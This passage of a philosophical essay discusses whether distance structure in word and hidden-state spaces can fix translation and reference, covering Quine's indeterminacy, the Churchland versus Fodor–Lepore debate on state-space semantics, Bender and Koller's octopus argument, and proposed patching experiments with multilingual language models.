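Someone who doesn't know German could pair the words in six ways. In case A, two of these pairings preserve every distance, namely the correct one and the one that matches "mother" with *Vater* and "father" with *Mutter*. That person couldn't tell from the distances alone which of the two is correct. In case B, only the correct pairing preserves every distance.

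Adding words can break the tie in case A. Suppose "pregnant" is 3 from "mother", 4 from "parent" and 5 from "father", and *schwanger* has the same distances from their translations. Then only one of the 24 ways to pair the four English words with the four German words preserves all six distances. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, so exact ties should be rare.

This responds to part of Quine's case. He also states his thesis for a single language: someone could systematically exchange its sentences for others that are in no way equivalent without changing any pattern of speech. Swapping "mother" and "father" in case A is a small example. If a space has no symmetries, no such exchange preserves its distances.

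However, real spaces never match exactly, so researchers need a standard for choosing the best match. Zhou and colleagues' linear map brought the vectors closer together than their rotation did, but the rotation was seven percentage points better at retrieval, so the two maps must have given different answers for at least 7% of the sentences. They are rival translation manuals on a small scale. Each is better by its own standard, and choosing between them required human translations.

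A unique match also doesn't rule out the reading on which "rabbit" applies to rabbit stages. Even if the distances pair "rabbit" with *lapin* and no other word, we can reinterpret both languages at once, so that both words apply to rabbit stages and "the same" and *le même* mean "stages of the same animal". This changes none of the distances. Richer structure can therefore settle which French word goes with "rabbit" without settling what the two words apply to.

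How much this matters depends on how severe the remaining indeterminacy is. In *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, Bostrom argues that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival translation schemes to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, whose different numbers don't lead anyone to doubt that temperature is real. The comparison works well for rabbits and rabbit stages, because one scheme can be systematically converted into the other. It works less well if Quine is right that two acceptable translation manuals could translate the same sentence differently, one as a truth and the other as a falsehood.

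### Can two networks have the same concepts?

Philosophers argued about content in different neural networks long before multilingual language models existed. In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed what became known as state-space semantics. On this view, a concept is a point, region or path in the space of a network's possible activity, and concepts that are close together have similar meanings.

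Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied in 1992 that this only makes sense within one space. Two brains have different numbers of neurons, and their neurons respond to different things. To compare positions across brains, we would first need to know which dimensions of the two spaces match in meaning, but the theory was meant to explain sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, later expanded into a journal article, proposed to ignore the dimensions and compare distances. For m items, each network has m(m − 1)/2 distances between pairs of items. The measure is the correlation between the two lists:

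similarity = correlation between d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i, j

Like CKA, it gives the same result however the spaces are rotated, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

They tested it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the light readings in one of four codes, as though each code belonged to a species with different eyes. Networks using the same code had correlations above 0.87. Among three of the codes, networks using different codes had correlations above 0.8. The result did not depend on network size either. Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with others using the same code. The fourth code agreed less well with the rest, and in a second experiment its correlation with one of them was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attributed that low correlation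 mostly to shorter training.

Churchland welcomed the work in 1998 as a decisive answer. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore argued that he had confused two kinds of space. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property, such as how heavy or how alive a thing is. So even if two networks have the same neural geometry, it takes a further argument to show that they have the same content.

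Their example is the concept of a rock. Suppose two people agree completely about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on every dimension they share, yet it would be odd to call them the same concept.

Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of meaning could ever replace sameness of meaning. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is comatose. Similarity also fails to carry over when words combine into sentences. The word "cat" is close in meaning to part of "The leopard is on the mat", since cats and leopards are both felines. That sentence in turn overlaps with "The explosion caused a lot of damage", since leopards and explosions are both dangerous, yet cats and explosions have nothing relevant in common.

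Evan Tiffany objected instead that Laakso and Cottrell's comparison was not purely internal, because they knew which points to compare only by labelling each one with the colour that caused it. Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, a chapter of his book *Neurophilosophy at Work*, admits this about the 1998 examples, but argues that the labels are unnecessary because the distances alone can determine which points correspond. In the parent, mother and father example, this is true of case B, but case A still needs labels.

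### What the multilingual results add to the dispute

The networks that Laakso and Cottrell compared were all taught the same five colour categories, which could by itself account for much of their agreement. The single-language models learned from different text, in different vocabularies, and without a common set of categories, so their agreement is harder to dismiss.

Some evidence now also supports matching without labels. Researchers have paired the words of two languages without a dictionary, and Jha and colleagues did something similar for different models of English text. Most work on hidden states in different languages still uses translated sentences to find the map, so Churchland's stronger claim remains mostly untested for hidden states.

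Interventions address an argument that researchers couldn't answer with the older networks. Fodor and Lepore imagined neurons whose activity makes an animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, with the same connections among themselves, their activity might have a different function or none. Comparing geometry can't detect this difference, but patching can, because it tests what a state does in its new surroundings. The results are mixed and support both sides. Copied concept states often have the expected effect, but Bogdanov and Huang made features more similar without reliably making them easier to exchange.

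The evidence partly contradicts the objection about combination. If small mismatches between words grew as words combined, whole sentences should correspond less well across languages than single words, but they corresponded better in experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Shao and colleagues. Averaging over many tokens could explain some of that, and finding the right sentence in a list is much easier than preserving its exact truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore's point about exactness still stands, because vectors that barely distinguish a good translation from a flawed one may not distinguish "dead" from "comatose" either.

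### Can structure fix what a word refers to?

The problem of rabbit stages concerns reference, the relation between a word and the things it applies to. *Climbing towards NLU* (Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which it defines as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Those intentions are usually about something outside language.

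In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages well enough to take one person's place in the conversation. Then a bear chases the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick and can't give useful advice.

Language models now handle requests like this easily, so the bear example no longer shows a limit on what they can do. But the argument was about understanding, and Bender and Koller could say that the models have read enough about sticks and bears to produce the right words. They made a similar point about translation, writing that a system that learned to translate accurately from unpaired text would seem to count against their argument, but might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Their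 argument also covers only models trained on form alone, and many current models train on images too.

In *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus*, Anders Søgaard (2023) replies that text may be enough to establish what words refer to. People everywhere write about a fairly stable world, so concepts occur together in similar patterns across languages, and these patterns resemble the structure of what people see. If a space learned from text and a space learned from images have nearly the same shape, the distances within each space determine which word goes with which kind of thing, just as they determined which word went with *Mutter*.

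The correspondence between languages would then be evidence that the structure of text comes from the world and not from the peculiarities of one language. But the proposal requires the two shapes to match closely, and Søgaard himself had argued in 2018, with Ruder and Vulić, that the word spaces of different languages are less alike than researchers had assumed. Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that images and captions match in broad categories but much less in detail, which might be enough to connect "dog" with dogs but not to distinguish a poodle from a spaniel.

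An older difficulty comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who pointed out in 1928 that any large enough collection of objects has any structure we like if we are free to choose which relations among them to consider. We could therefore match the word space to the world in countless useless ways by defining strange enough relations. Søgaard can reply that similarity in appearance is not a strange relation, since people and vision models both use it. But then structure alone does not determine the match, because someone has decided which relations count.

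Even a perfect match might not be what makes a word refer to something. Some philosophers hold that a word refers through a chain of use that leads back to the thing it names. If so, "rabbit" and *lapin* could both refer to rabbits in a network's output because the people who wrote its training text had met rabbits. The geometry would help us discover what the words refer to, but it wouldn't be the reason they refer to it.

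### Rivers, colours and wedding dresses

French speakers distinguish a *fleuve*, which flows into the sea, from a *rivière*, which flows into another river. The Rhône is a *fleuve* and the Saône, which joins it at Lyon, is a *rivière*. English speakers call both rivers, so no single meaning can exactly match "river" and both French words.

The mismatch between words for rivers is a different problem from the one about rabbit stages. There is no fact about which translation is right for the rabbits, but it is a fact that the river words do not match. Quine describes a similar mismatch, in which islanders have one short expression for both their half-brothers and pelicans. He regards this as a genuine difference between their language and English, which a linguist can establish by observing when people agree to use the expression.

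A model could still represent the French distinction in a language-independent way. To test this, an experimenter could copy the state at "river" in an English passage about the Rhône into a French prompt that allows either *fleuve* or *rivière*, then do the same for the Saône. If the model produced *fleuve* for the Rhône and *rivière* for the Saône, the English state must have encoded the distinction, even though the English word doesn't make it. If it produced *rivière* both times, the state may encode only the English category.

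Success would suggest that the common space contains distinctions finer than the words of any one language, with each word covering a region of the space. That is probably the best version of the fourth premise. It replaces the idea that a word and its translation have the same meaning with the idea that both draw on a shared set of distinctions. But a network can only learn distinctions that some text reflects, and it is more likely to learn those it needs for choosing words. Adding a language that divides up rivers differently may therefore change the set. The content would then belong to no single language, but it would still depend on which languages the model learned.

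The same issue is easier to check with colour words, because instruments can measure light. Russian speakers call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*, and have no everyday word that covers both. Laakso and Cottrell's networks all learned the same five colour categories, so their experiment doesn't show whether colour concepts agree despite such differences. A fairer test would be to train some networks with one category for blue and others with two, then compare the distances among the blue samples. If training with two categories pushed light and dark blue further apart, the geometry would partly reflect vocabulary, even when the light was identical.

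Words that apply to the same things but have different associations are harder still. In the wedding dress example, suppose the English and Chinese terms apply to exactly the same garments and differ only in the colour associated with them. Do their meanings differ? If every association counts, hardly any two speakers mean the same thing by any word. Fodor and Lepore use the example of Nebraska. One person may know that it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another may never have heard of Guadalajara. If only some associations count, we need a principled distinction between a word's meaning and what people merely believe about the thing. Quine denied that there is such a distinction, and Fodor and Lepore doubt that anyone can draw one.

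Geometry can't separate meaning from association, because every association can affect the distance between two states. Patching a state from one language into a sentence in another gives a more practical answer, but that answer depends on the question. The state for the Chinese word might work perfectly in an English sentence about who wears the dress and produce the wrong answer in one about its colour. The Chinese and English states would then be interchangeable for some purposes but not others, and there might be no further fact about whether the concept is the same.

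### Conclusions that do not need neutral meanings

Someone who rejects the fourth premise can still accept nearly all the evidence and draw one of several weaker conclusions from it, each of which leads to different predictions.

The most cautious interpretation is that words are related to one another in similar ways across languages, and networks learn those relations. This leaves open what any single state means. It is compatible even with Quine's view that two translation schemes can be equivalent as wholes when they fit all the same behaviour, and can conflict only when someone takes a sentence out of its scheme. If this interpretation is correct, separately trained networks should match best where vocabularies have a rich and similar internal structure, as Thompson and colleagues found for numbers and family relations.

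A second option is to talk only about function and claim that a state from one language can replace a state from another in specified tasks. This is more useful to an engineer than a claim about meaning because it indicates which changes made in one language should carry over to another. It is also easier to refute, since if the swap fails on any of those tasks, that task has to be dropped from the claim.

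Another possibility is that the common content is whatever translators usually preserve between these languages, and that a network learns their habits from seeing many translations. If translators always wrote "river" for *fleuve*, the network would learn to treat the two as equivalent. This explanation fits models trained on parallel text well, but it is harder to apply to the single-language networks, which could not have learned such habits from paired sentences.

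The strongest conclusion short of language-independent meaning is that a multilingual model combines the distinctions made in its training languages and represents them with many of the same states whichever language it is reading. French, for example, distinguishes a river that reaches the sea (fleuve) from one that joins another river (rivière). If the conclusion is right, training a model on French should make its states more sensitive to this difference when it reads about rivers in English. Comparison with an English-only model trained on the same facts about the Rhône and the Saône would show how much of that sensitivity came from the French words and how much from the facts.
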